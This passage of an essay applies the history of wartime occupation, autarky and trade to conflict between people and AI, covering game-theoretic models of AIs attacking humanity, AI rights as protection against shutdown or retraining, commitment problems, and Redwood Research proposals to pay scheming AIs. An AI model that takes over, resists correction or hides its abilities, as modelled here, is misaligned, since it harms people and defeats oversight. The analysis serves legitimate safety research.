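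In the Netherlands, Germany mostly bought output with Dutch money, while in eastern Europe its forces mostly plundered. *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?* (2008), also by Klemann, finds that Dutch industrial production did not fall until after 1941, and that the first year and a half of occupation was the best period in a decade.

| Region | Contribution per head (marks) |
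|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1,170 |
| Bohemia and Moravia | 1,019 |
| Balkans | 420 |
| Eastern Europe | 90 |

Income per head before the war was about twice as high in western Europe as in eastern Europe, but the west's contribution per head was thirteen times as large. Part of the gap arises because the table leaves out loot and forced labor, and the east supplied a great deal of both. There was also far more fighting in the east. Still, the figures suggest that plunder was a poor way to raise revenue.

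The occupation was also far deadlier in eastern Europe, where Klemann estimates that economic hardship killed 6.7 percent of the prewar population, compared with 0.6 percent in western Europe. Nazi racism was one reason, but the usefulness of people's work also mattered. The Nazis considered Czechs inferior too, yet gave them larger rations than anyone else in occupied Europe to keep Czech factories producing.

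Germany bought iron ore and ball bearings from neutral Sweden without conquering it. In *The economics of neutrality in the Second World War*, Eric Golson argues that the neutral countries survived by maintaining some military defense and making themselves useful to both sides. None could have defeated a German invasion, but an invasion would have used up German military resources and might have interrupted supplies Germany was already getting.

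### Why modern industry may be worth less to a conqueror

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that these results still apply to the richest countries. He first questions Liberman's choice of cases. The sample includes only countries that were successfully invaded, and a country that is easy to invade may also be easy to control. Germany's success in France does not show how it would have fared in Britain, where people were more determined to resist.

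Soviet control of eastern Europe is the only case after 1945 and the weakest evidence that conquest pays. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from its other new satellites, and later it subsidized them. By one estimate, the whole Soviet empire cost 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980, and nearly two-thirds of that was spent in eastern Europe. Liberman answers that the satellites spent more on their armies than they received in subsidies, and that those armies served Soviet defense. Brooks doubts that Moscow could have relied on those armies in a war.

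His main argument is that production has changed. An invader in 1940 could capture nearly everything needed to make a car. By the 1990s, the engine, transmission and body might come from different countries. An invader who captured the transmission factory would have to find the other parts or sell transmissions to a foreign carmaker. The carmaker might buy them for a while but would look for another supplier, because the factory might be bombed or come under sanctions.

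Skilled work is also hard for a conqueror to exploit. A machine may be of little use without the people trained to run it. A guard can count the sacks a laborer fills, but cannot easily tell whether an engineer staring out of a window is thinking or shirking. Close supervision may also discourage new ideas, and investors will not fund risky inventions if the ruler might confiscate the results. Money is even harder to capture than expertise. When Iraqi forces searched the bank computers in Kuwait City in 1990, the cash had already been moved abroad electronically.

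Companies can also buy foreign assets that an army might once have seized. By 1989, American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, so Brooks thinks the United States would gain nothing by invading.

He has good evidence that production had spread across borders, but he deduces the effect on conquest instead of observing it. He admits that a strong test is impossible, because nobody has recently conquered a highly advanced economy. His argument also applies less to oil, grain and minerals, which an occupier can sell without much help from inventors.

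Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 offers newer examples, though from heavy industry. The siege of Mariupol wrecked Azovstal, one of Europe's largest steelworks. Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station largely intact, but the plant supplied no electricity for at least three years from that September. Many of its trained staff left, but it also stood near the front line, and the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 drained its main source of cooling water. Russia also gained farmland, coal mines and ports, so the fate of two plants cannot show whether the occupation as a whole has paid.

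### An AI that brings its own workers

All these occupiers needed other people to run what they had captured, but an AI might use its own copies and robots instead. Copies that had read a factory's manuals and maintenance records could take over much of the work, so the AI would lose less than Germany did when trained workers fled. The AI would still need the workers' unwritten knowledge for a while, and departing workers could break the machines or erase the records. But its need for workers would protect people only until it had learned to run the machines itself.

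Coercion would also be easier for an AI that did not need people's work. Germany needed French people to work, so it had to pay wages, leave a government in place and provide at least some food. The AI would only have to keep people away from the factory. The contrast between Czech workers and the people of occupied eastern Europe suggests how badly an occupier with no regard for people may treat those whose work it does not want.

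Foreign suppliers could still be an obstacle. France had factories and skilled workers, but it could not produce what Germany wanted without enough coal. An AI that seized a car plant would also depend on suppliers, and if they stopped selling, it would have to seize their plants too or build its own. But suppliers would stop only if they were willing to lose the business, and Sweden kept selling iron ore to Germany for most of the war.

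## Repeated exchange, enforceable contracts and shifting power

A buyer who expects years of deliveries has a reason not to rob the supplier, because a robbery would end the deliveries. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this reasoning to argue that people would be safer if the law let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue.

The scenario starts with a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals people do not want. By default it belongs to a company, which would gain by replacing it with an AI whose goals are closer to the company's. The police and courts would support the company, so the AI has reason to fear people in general. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. People can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and the AI can attack by permanently taking away people's power.

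| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

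A legal right not to be deleted would help only if there were enough to divide between people and the AI. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them but had to leave it something. The AI would need more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people would need more than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000 in total, people can keep 3,500 and leave the AI 1,500. If it yields only 3,999, no division satisfies both. People would also lose whatever the AI gained from the right, so the AI would doubt that they would respect it for long.

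### Many small trades

The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a party gets 3 by keeping the bargain and 5 by taking the goods without paying. If the victim can sue, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

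Filan (2025) asked Salib in *44*, a podcast interview, whether a good reputation would work as well as a contract. Salib answered that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Reputation would also do little for an AI whose owner could legally empty its account.

A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade again the next day, whereas they can fight only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both do better by trading than by attacking.

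Salib and Goldstein's calculation replaces everything the attacker has earned with a flat 5,000, so an AI that had already made 3,000 trades would lose 4,000 by attacking. A real AI would probably keep its earlier earnings and add whatever it seized. Only the prospect of future trades would then restrain it. If both sides knew that the 2,000th trade would be the last, each would do better to attack at that point. Expecting this, each would attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires trade with no fixed end.

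### Patience

Future trades are worth less to an AI that wants resources soon. If δ now stands for the value to the AI of one unit received a round later, trading forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), by the same sum as for Thompson's yearly tax. This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but if δ is 0.9994 or lower, no number of rounds is enough.

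| δ | Value of trading forever | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never enough |
| 0.99 | 300 | Never enough |

The patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, the AI must value a unit next year at least 80 percent as much as a unit today. If they trade once a year, it must value it at least 99.94 percent as much.

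Doubt that trade will continue has the same effect as impatience. Suppose a perfectly patient AI believes there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that trade will end permanently. It expects about 1,000 more trades, worth 3,000 in total, so it gains more by attacking. That is about a 31 percent chance per year, which might be realistic for an AI that expects newer models to take its customers.

Patience also favors trade only because the game stops after an attack, so the winner earns nothing more. In reality, a captured power station would keep producing electricity. If the AI could earn 3 a round from what it had captured, on top of the original 5,000, it would do better to attack however patient it was. For patience to favor trade, the gain of 3 must therefore be what people's cooperation adds to what the AI could earn alone with everything people own.

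Salib and Goldstein recognize this limit. They apply their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which could lose a war or suffer heavy losses in one. They say that these rights will not protect people once human labor is worth nothing to AIs. Like Noah Smith, they expect human labor to keep its value for a long time if AIs are short of chips, but not if they are short of energy.

### Trust

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts them. Let V be the value of lasting trade and p the probability, in the AI's view, that people will trade instead of attacking. Offering to trade is worth pV, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so the AI should trade when

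p > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

If V is 5,100, the AI must be 91 percent sure that people will trade. If V is 6,000, it must be 50 percent sure, and if V is 14,000, only 10 percent. So peace would be very fragile if trade were barely better than a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be large enough to make peace the natural choice. They also recommend giving AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them safely. Giving up the profit from exploitation would be better evidence of people's intentions than a promise.

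Trade can also fail to keep the peace if it restrains only one side. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that extends Salib and Goldstein's game, imagines an AI that already manages supply chains and power grids. In one version, peace is worth 3,500 to each side, while a one-sided attack is worth 4,000 to the AI if it attacks and 3,000 to people if they do. People would prefer peace, but they know the AI will attack, so they attack too. In another version, the AI also relies heavily on people to run its data centers. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side, while a one-sided attack is worth only 3,000 to the AI if it attacks and 2,000 to people if they do. Peace becomes an equilibrium, though mutual attack remains one. The essay points out that an AI would deal with particular companies and governments, which may have different interests from humanity as a whole.

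### Objections to giving AIs rights

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, fears that giving AIs rights would prevent people from shutting them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law often has to balance one person's rights against another's. It argues that, with suitable legal procedures, an off-switch for AIs with rights would be at least as safe and practical as one for AIs without them. Salib and Goldstein add that if an AI tried to overthrow humanity, people would probably override its rights anyway. But an AI can rely less on its rights if people can easily withdraw them.

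Rights could also help an AI arm itself. Filan suggested that an AI might buy computing power from people and use it to get better at war before delivering anything in return, and that each side might gain by striking first. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about these risks. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful AI might grow rich through trade until it no longer feared or needed people. Rights would then have delayed the war but made it harder for people to win. They think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, such an AI attacks immediately if it has no rights. This argument is weaker if an immediate attack is unlikely.

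Filan's most serious objection was that both sides might foresee AIs becoming far stronger than people. People would then want to attack before that happened, and AIs would want to attack before people did. Salib replied that the incentive to attack depends on when people's work stops being worth buying, not on strength alone, and that comparative advantage makes that date hard to predict. He had already agreed that if everyone could see such a date coming soon, the fighting would start now. He had also pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources by force, but buys its coffee instead. However, an AI might be able to replace human workers with copies of itself, an option the United States does not have with Guatemala's workers.

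### When power is shifting

Filan's objection describes a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. The political scientist James Fearon used this idea in 1995 to explain why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. In 2006, Robert Powell showed how large, rapid shifts in power can cause such wars.

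Suppose people and an AI must divide resources worth 100. Each side would lose 10 by fighting a war, and the winner would take all 100. People now have a 60 percent chance of winning, but they expect that chance to fall to 20 percent.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People's expected result from war | 50 | 10 |
| AI's expected result from war | 30 | 70 |
| Shares for people that both sides prefer to war | 50 to 70 | 10 to 30 |

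The AI might promise to leave people 50 if they do not attack. That is as much as people would get by fighting now, and the AI would keep 50 instead of the 30 it expects from war. But even if the AI was sincere when it made the promise, it would have a reason to break it once it was stronger. It could then get 70 by fighting, so it would not leave people more than 30. People can foresee this, and they do better to fight now.

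With these numbers, people have a reason to fight early if their chance of winning will fall by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides would lose a total of 20 in a war. If their chance fell only from 60 to 45 percent, the AI could later leave people as much as 55 and do no worse than by fighting, so its promise of 50 could be credible.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to trade avoid this problem because trade benefits both sides, but this works only if the gains are large enough. Suppose peace would also bring each side 15 from later trade. The AI would then give up as much as 45 of the resources to avoid war. Adding their own 15 from trade, people could get up to 60, more than the 50 they expect from fighting now. If trade brought each side only 5, people could get at most 40 and would still do better to fight. Each side must therefore gain at least 10 from trade, and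 those gains must still be available after the AI has become stronger. Even then, the AI might use its strength to demand a much larger share.

### What could make a promise hold

An outside enforcer can solve the problem if it is strong enough. Courts can make a company pay its debts, but they could not restrain an AI that could defeat the police and army.

Other AIs might be able to enforce an AI's promise to people. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs would value a legal agreement with people partly because it would protect them from one another. If rivals would help people against an AI that broke its promise, people's chance of winning might fall to 45 percent instead of 20, and the promise of 50 could hold. But the rivals would need different goals from the first AI, since copies with the same goals might act as one. They would also have to expect to gain more by defending people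 than by dividing people's property among themselves.

People could also try to limit how far power shifts. If their chance of winning stopped falling at 40 percent, the AI could credibly leave them up to 50. Slowing the decline would not be enough if everyone still expected their chance to fall to 20 percent.

Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. But people would have to detect violations early, because an AI that had already become much stronger could ignore the penalties. Salib and Goldstein also suggest preparing a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing that production would hurt AIs more than people. If this threat raised the AI's later cost of war from 10 to 30, the AI would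 again be willing to leave people up to 50.

The AI could also pay in advance. Suppose it hands over 50 while people are still strong. If it later fought for the other 50, it would expect 0.8 × 50 − 10, or 30. So the AI can expect at least 30 and people at least 50, which is what each side would expect from a war now. This works only if the AI can't take the payment back. It could seize land again, but it could not easily take back the knowledge of how to cure a disease.

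The two sides could also trade in installments. If an AI trades 100 medicines for 100 blocks of computing time, one at a time, neither side can gain more than one installment by cheating. This works best when no single installment makes either side much stronger. Enough installments of computing time could still shift the balance of power.

### Proposals for deals with AIs

People have to make believable promises too, and an AI has good reasons to doubt them. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests paying misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over. In return, these AIs would help people prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous AIs. The offer would have to be generous to offset the risk that people would not pay. For example, if an AI would accept 10 for certain but sees only a one-in-four chance of being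 paid, people would have to offer 40.

The AI might not believe the offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that it is hard for AIs to trust what people tell them because people control what AIs see and remember. An AI that revealed its misalignment in response to a fake offer might be retrained instead of paid.

AIs also cannot legally own property, so someone could later take back money paid to them. One proposed solution is a trust that would hold the money for an AI, with human trustees who could face legal action if they betrayed its interests. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies more on particular people keeping their promises and less on courts ruling for AIs in unfamiliar cases.

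*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors payments that an AI can quickly verify and people cannot take back. It also recommends buying things that people can check immediately, such as evidence that an AI has been hiding its abilities, rather than a promise never to seize power, which people cannot check in advance. The essay warns that there may be little time for such deals, because if AIs improve very quickly, they could go from too weak to need paying to too strong to accept anything people can offer.

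Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an early experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the AI model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving them. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model accepted a deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behavior no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish did, so the experiment does not show that payment was what mattered.

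Transformer also describes a proposal for companies to mark genuine offers with a tag they would never use dishonestly, and to compensate AIs they had deceived in safety tests. But payments could also cause problems. For example, an AI that could earn $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence to sell.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on rebellion. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it valued resources by their square root, for instance, it would accept a certain 64 in place of an 80 percent chance of getting 100. Ignoring the cost of fighting, people could then keep up to 36, compared with 20 if the AI were indifferent to risk and required 80. People could therefore keep the peace with a strong AI while offering it less, but only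 if they could train its attitude to risk despite having failed to give it the goals they wanted.

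## Fear of losing supplies: Japan and Germany between the wars

A country that doubts its suppliers may make its own food and fuel even when imports are much cheaper. *Security-driven autarky* means giving up gains from trade so that an enemy cannot cripple the country in a war by cutting off its supplies. It works like insurance. Suppose a country can import its oil for 100 a year or make the same amount from coal for 150. If losing its imports for a year would do 1,000 of damage, the extra 50 is worth paying when the chance of losing them is above 5 percent a year.

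A country that cannot make enough of what it needs at home might try to conquer the places that produce it. Japan and Germany pursued both domestic production and conquest.

### When dependence favors war

Liberal theorists of international relations argue that trade discourages war because fighting interrupts it. Realists, who emphasize the struggle for power, answer that a country dependent on imports is vulnerable and may seize what it needs. Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that either can be right, depending on whether the country expects trade to continue. He points out that Germany and Japan were more dependent on trade in the 1920s than in the late 1930s, but sought war only in the later period.

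Let B be the value of future trade if it continues, C the loss if it stops, and p the chance that it continues. Let W be the expected value of seizing supplies, after allowing for the cost of war and the chance of defeat. The country does better to keep trading while

pB − (1 − p)C > W

Suppose war would leave either of two countries 20 worse off, so W is −20. One country depends little on trade, and would gain 20 if trade continued and lose 10 if it stopped. The other depends heavily on trade, and would gain or lose 100.

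| Chance that trade continues | Value of trading, light dependence | Value of trading, heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17 | 80 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | −1 | −40 |

When trade looks secure, the heavily dependent country has much more reason to keep the peace. But if the chance of trade continuing falls below 40 percent, it does better to fight, even though it expects the war to leave it worse off. The other country never has a reason to fight. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) describe a similar disagreement today over whether China's need for Taiwanese chips deters an invasion of Taiwan or gives China a reason to invade.

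Gartzke objects that Copeland's theory is still the liberal argument about what a country would lose by going to war, since that argument was always about future trade. This seems right, but the theory also needs to explain why a country would expect to lose its trade. Bonfatti and O'Rourke offer one explanation in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*. In their model, a fast-growing "follower" needs more and more imported raw materials, and a stronger "leader" can blockade it in wartime.

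Suppose, as a simplification, that each weapon needs one unit of industry and one of raw materials, and that each side's chance of winning is its share of all the weapons. The leader has 100 units of both throughout. The follower's industry grows while its mines run down.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's industry | 50 | 60 |
| Follower's own raw materials | 40 | 30 |
| Its chance of winning if it can import | 33% | 38% |
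| Its chance of winning under blockade | 29% | 23% |

If the follower can import during a war, it gains by waiting, and the leader may attack first because of the commitment problem. If the leader can blockade the follower, the follower becomes weaker in war even as it grows richer, so the follower may attack first. It may also invade a region rich in raw materials, even if it knows the leader will then enter the war.

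Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that a weak country may fight even if its strength is growing. A dominant supplier cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, which discourages the weaker country from investing. Suppose an investment of I produces goods worth 20√I. A country that keeps everything it makes does best to invest 100, which leaves 100 after costs. If it expects to keep only 30 percent, it invests 9, which leaves 51 for the two sides to share. In the model, war breaks out when this loss exceeds the two sides' combined cost of fighting. The risk is lower if the weaker country has its own sphere of influence, or if international institutions make it costly for the supplier to single it out.

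### Japan

After the First World War, a group of Japanese officers concluded that future wars would be long, and that a country relying on others for war materials would lose. Their main example was Germany, which Britain had blockaded. The historian Michael Barnhart describes these officers in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) and in an interview for ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*. He says their search for security gradually became a drive for empire.

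The Depression made their case more persuasive. Japan paid for its raw materials largely by exporting silk and cotton cloth. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, and Britain and its empire soon began to favor one another's goods. In September 1931, the Japanese army seized Manchuria, which had coal, iron and farmland. Japan then built a yen bloc, an area that traded in Japanese currency and included Korea, Taiwan, Manchuria and later parts of China.

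The bloc did not make Japan self-sufficient. Bonfatti and O'Rourke give the shares of several materials that Japan produced for itself just before the war:

| Material | Share of Japan's consumption produced at home |
|---|---|
| Steel | 62.2% |
| Aluminum | 40.6% |
| Salt | 31.3% |
| Crude oil | 20.2% |
| Iron ore | 16.7% |

Oil was Japan's most dangerous shortage because most of it came from the United States. Bonfatti and O'Rourke put the American share of Japan's oil at two-thirds in 1936, and Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"* puts the American share of its oil imports at about 80 percent by 1941. The United States also produced more than 60 percent of the world's oil, so Japan could not easily find another supplier.

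Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, argues that the United States deliberately made Japan dependent on its oil. He finds that the United States had become Japan's largest and most stable oil supplier by the late 1920s, partly to keep Japan from renewing its ties with Britain. If he is right, the oil trade is an example of Hirschman's influence effect.

In 1937, Japan went to war with China. The war used up fuel and metal, so Japan needed more American supplies, while its conduct in China made the United States less willing to sell them. The next steps followed quickly:

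- In January 1940, the United States ended its 1911 trade treaty with Japan.
- In July 1940, Congress let the president ban exports of strategic goods, and bans on aviation fuel and scrap metal soon followed.
- In the same year, Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina.
- On July 2, 1941, Japan's leaders decided to advance further into Southeast Asia, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.
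- In late July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets, and oil sales stopped.

Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt meant to cut off all oil to Japan. Bonfatti and O'Rourke follow the view that he intended a partial embargo and that State Department officials made it complete. Lehmann thinks the full embargo was deliberate. Either way, Japan could only expect its stocks to shrink.

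Japanese planners estimated that an empire including Southeast Asia would supply every major strategic material except nickel. But taking Southeast Asia meant fighting the United States, whose economy was more than four times the size of Japan's. The planners could see that waiting would weaken Japan, and they treated the shortage as a reason to fight at once. On December 7, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

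This is close to Copeland's theory, except that Japan could probably have bought oil again if it had withdrawn from China, as the United States demanded, and its leaders were unwilling to do so. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, a discussion of Copeland's later book, Benjamin Fordham points out that assassinations had helped decide who those leaders were. In 1936, rebel officers had murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to restrain military spending. Many of the leaders who chose war expected to lose, but still preferred it to giving up Japan's position as a great power. Different leaders with the same oil figures might have chosen peace.

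### Germany

Before the First World War, 74 percent of Germany's imported food and raw materials came by sea. The British blockade contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths from hunger and disease. In November 1937, Hitler told his military commanders that countries that depended on foreign trade were weak in war, and that Britain controlled the sea routes Germany used. He proposed taking land that produced raw materials, preferably next to Germany.

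Germany had also experienced the risks of depending on foreign loans. Monteiro and Debs report that it borrowed 27 billion marks from private American lenders between 1921 and 1931, more than the 19.1 billion it owed in reparations over those years. Long-term lending began to dry up in late 1928, and by early 1933 a third of German workers were unemployed. The Nazis told voters that economic dependence on other countries was to blame.

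By 1934, Germany was short of the foreign currency it needed for imports. In June, the government suspended payments on its foreign debts. Under its New Plan that autumn, officials decided which imports the country could buy. In *Did Economics Cause World War II?*, a review of Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Gordon (2008) asks why Germany did not devalue its currency, which would have made its exports cheaper. Tooze answers that devaluation would have made foreign debts harder to repay, but Gordon finds this unconvincing because Germany had already stopped paying them. The shortage therefore resulted partly from the government's own choices.

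The German government wanted to replace imported gasoline with fuel made from coal. The main method, hydrogenation, combined coal with hydrogen at high pressure and 400 to 600 degrees Celsius. In December 1933, the chemical company IG Farben got a guaranteed price and guaranteed sales for its synthetic gasoline, as the Nuremberg trial records in the Mazal Library show. The following year, the government forced brown-coal companies to form a joint business and pay for more plants.

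Synthetic gasoline cost about twice as much as ordinary gasoline, according to Science News' *From the October 12, 1935, issue* (1935). Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, writes that imports were several times cheaper. An IG Farben manager told British investigators after the war, for a BIOS report, that production cost the equivalent of 240 to 250 marks a ton by hydrogenation and 320 by the other main process. By December 1936, the duty on imported gasoline was 270.90 marks a ton, more than the whole cost of making a ton by hydrogenation. Drivers paid for much of this protection, as a Berlin newspaper complained.

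Hitler's Four-Year Plan of 1936 went further. Its main concerns were fuel, rubber and iron, according to *Did Raw Material Shortages Decide World War Two?* (Schmelzing 2017). Synthetic rubber, like synthetic fuel, cost far more than the natural product. Hermann Göring, who ran the plan, promised that Germany would be fully independent in fuel within eighteen months. He expected ten new hydrogenation plants, costing 1.15 billion marks, to help raise fuel production from 1.4 million tons in 1936 to 4.3 million in 1940. The plants ran short of steel, workers and private money. In 1938 the government cut the fuel target by 15 percent, and production still fell about 5 percent short of the new target.

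Synthetic production nearly doubled between 1936 and 1939, but Germany was still far from self-sufficient. Krammer gives its yearly fuel supply when the war began:

| Source | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| Synthetic fuel | 1,467,000 |
| German crude oil and imports | 1,454,000 |
| Austrian crude oil | 900,000 |
| Total | 3,821,000 |

Britain imported about 12 million tons that year. Even the most optimistic German estimate was that motor fuel would last 5.2 months and diesel 3.2 months. Germany also still relied heavily or entirely on imports for copper, nickel, rubber and bauxite, the ore used to make aluminum.

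Germany used conquest and diplomacy to get some of the materials that the factories could not supply. It took over Austria in 1938 and most of Czechoslovakia by March 1939, gaining coal, iron ore and heavy industry. In August 1939 it signed a pact with the Soviet Union, and Hitler told his commanders that they no longer needed to fear a blockade. The Soviet Union supplied 74 percent of Germany's imported phosphates, 67 percent of its imported asbestos and 34 percent of its oil in 1940, but Germany invaded it in June 1941.

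### Why self-sufficiency first required more imports

Germany's synthetic fuel plants needed steel, and its steelworks needed foreign ore. Rearmament also used more fuel, so oil imports kept rising even as the new plants opened. Japan had a similar problem. Factories and railways in Manchuria needed machinery, and much of what Japan sold within the yen bloc earned yen, which could not buy American oil.

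Suppose a country imports goods worth 100 a year and decides to make goods worth 40 of that itself. Building the factories takes two years, during which it must import an extra 30 a year in steel and machines.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 100 | 130 a year | 60 a year |

For two years, the country is more vulnerable than if it had done nothing. If its suppliers see the factories as preparation for war, they may stop selling before the country can finish them. If the country expects this, it has a reason to seize the missing materials now. Copeland calls the wider pattern a trade-security spiral, in which each side's attempts to become less dependent give the other a reason to do the same.

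### Sanctions

The League of Nations was supposed to prevent wars by threatening aggressors with economic isolation. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that this threat encouraged some countries to make themselves harder to isolate. In November 1935, the League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, but they did not cover oil, and Italy completed its conquest the following May. German and Japanese leaders had seen that dozens of countries could agree to restrict an aggressor's trade, and that the aggressor could hold out. Hitler ordered the Four-Year Plan a few months after the conquest.

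Hitler also used the threat to justify aggression. In an April 1939 speech, he said that a people facing a boycott would not starve but would be "all the more willing to fight".

Sanctions probably sped up Germany's drive for self-sufficiency, but they cannot have started it, because the guarantee to IG Farben and the New Plan both came before the League acted against Italy. Mulder's argument also doesn't show that selling freely to Germany and Japan would have been safer, since both would have used some of the goods to arm. Sanctions are most likely to backfire when they are threatening enough to make a country prepare for them, but too weak or slow to stop it.

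### Whether military aims came first

Many historians would reverse the order of events in Copeland's theory, in which fear of a blockade led Germany to seek an empire. On their view, Germany already wanted an empire, knew that seeking one would bring a blockade, and prepared for it. Evans, in *Autarky*, describes German self-sufficiency as a way to get by until the conquest of new land in the east. The New York Sun's *On the Eve Of Destruction*, another review of Tooze, also stresses that Hitler came to power with plans for a racial empire.

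German rearmament was well under way before the Four-Year Plan, and it used up foreign currency that could have bought other imports. According to Times Higher Education's *Hitler's American dream*, military spending rose from 1 percent of German output in 1933 to 10 percent in 1935 and 20 percent in 1938.

The invasion of the Soviet Union is also hard to explain as a response to losing trade, since the Soviets were supplying Germany. Hitler might still have feared that they would stop, or would use Germany's dependence to demand more. But he had written in the 1920s about taking Soviet land, long before those deliveries began.

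Tooze gives economics a larger role without denying the racism. He argues that Hitler saw the United States, with its huge territory, as Germany's main future rival, and wanted eastern Europe to provide land and resources on the same scale. Gordon replies that more land could not solve the problem Hitler thought he had. Germany had 2.1 hectares of farmland per farm worker, compared with 3.8 in Britain, but Poland had only 1.8. Adding Poland would have lowered Germany's average unless Germany removed the Poles. Nazi planners intended to remove as many as 45 million people from eastern Europe, mostly by killing them. Germany could instead have moved some of its farm workers into factories, which had plenty of jobs after 1936.

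Germany also had an alternative to conquest and isolation. In April 1939, Roosevelt offered to discuss freer trade if Hitler promised not to attack any of more than thirty listed countries. Monteiro and Debs rightly reply that the United States could not have bound itself to generous terms forever, but Hitler did not try to find out how strong a promise he could get.

Hu (2021) notes that Copeland's theory assumes states mainly want security. That assumption fits some Japanese planners better than it fits Hitler. Even for Japan, fear of losing supplies explains the decision to attack in 1941 much better than it explains the war in China, which did much to provoke the embargo. In Germany, the fear explains why the government paid so much for synthetic fuel, and perhaps why Hitler was in a hurry, but not why he wanted an empire.

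After 1945, West Germany and Japan still lacked oil and many other materials, yet both grew rich by importing them. Their success shows that a shortage of raw materials need not lead to conquest. Monteiro and Debs credit international trade rules that made it harder for the United States to put economic pressure on a particular country. But both countries also had new governments and American military protection, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

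### Trading under the threat of a cutoff

An agent that trades under threat of being cut off has a reason to gather its own supplies, even if it has no other desire for power. An AI that bought electricity from a town's power company would be in this position if the town could switch it off. It might build its own power station even if that cost more, just as Germany made gasoline from coal despite the higher cost. The AI would first need to buy turbines and cable, so it might depend on outsiders more than ever during construction.

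The AI could reduce the risk more cheaply by keeping a reserve or buying from several companies, if people let it. People could also make the threat less frightening by limiting when they would use it. In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, the leader can similarly give up its ability to blockade the follower. This can prevent a war if the follower's dependence on imports is growing quickly and its overall strength is not. But if the follower is catching up fast, the leader always keeps that ability. People would likewise have the most reason to keep their ability to cut off an AI's power when the AI is improving rapidly, which would give the AI more reason to find its own power.

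## Trade between rivals: relative gains and security costs

A country whose own supplies are secure may still refuse a profitable sale because of what the sale does for the buyer. Political scientists give two reasons, which people often confuse. *Relative gains* are how much one side gains compared with the other, and a country may turn down a deal that would make it richer because its rival would gain more. A *security externality* is an effect of trade on military safety that the traders' prices do not reflect. For example, a rival that saves money by trading can spend it on arms, whichever side gained more.

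### Relative gains

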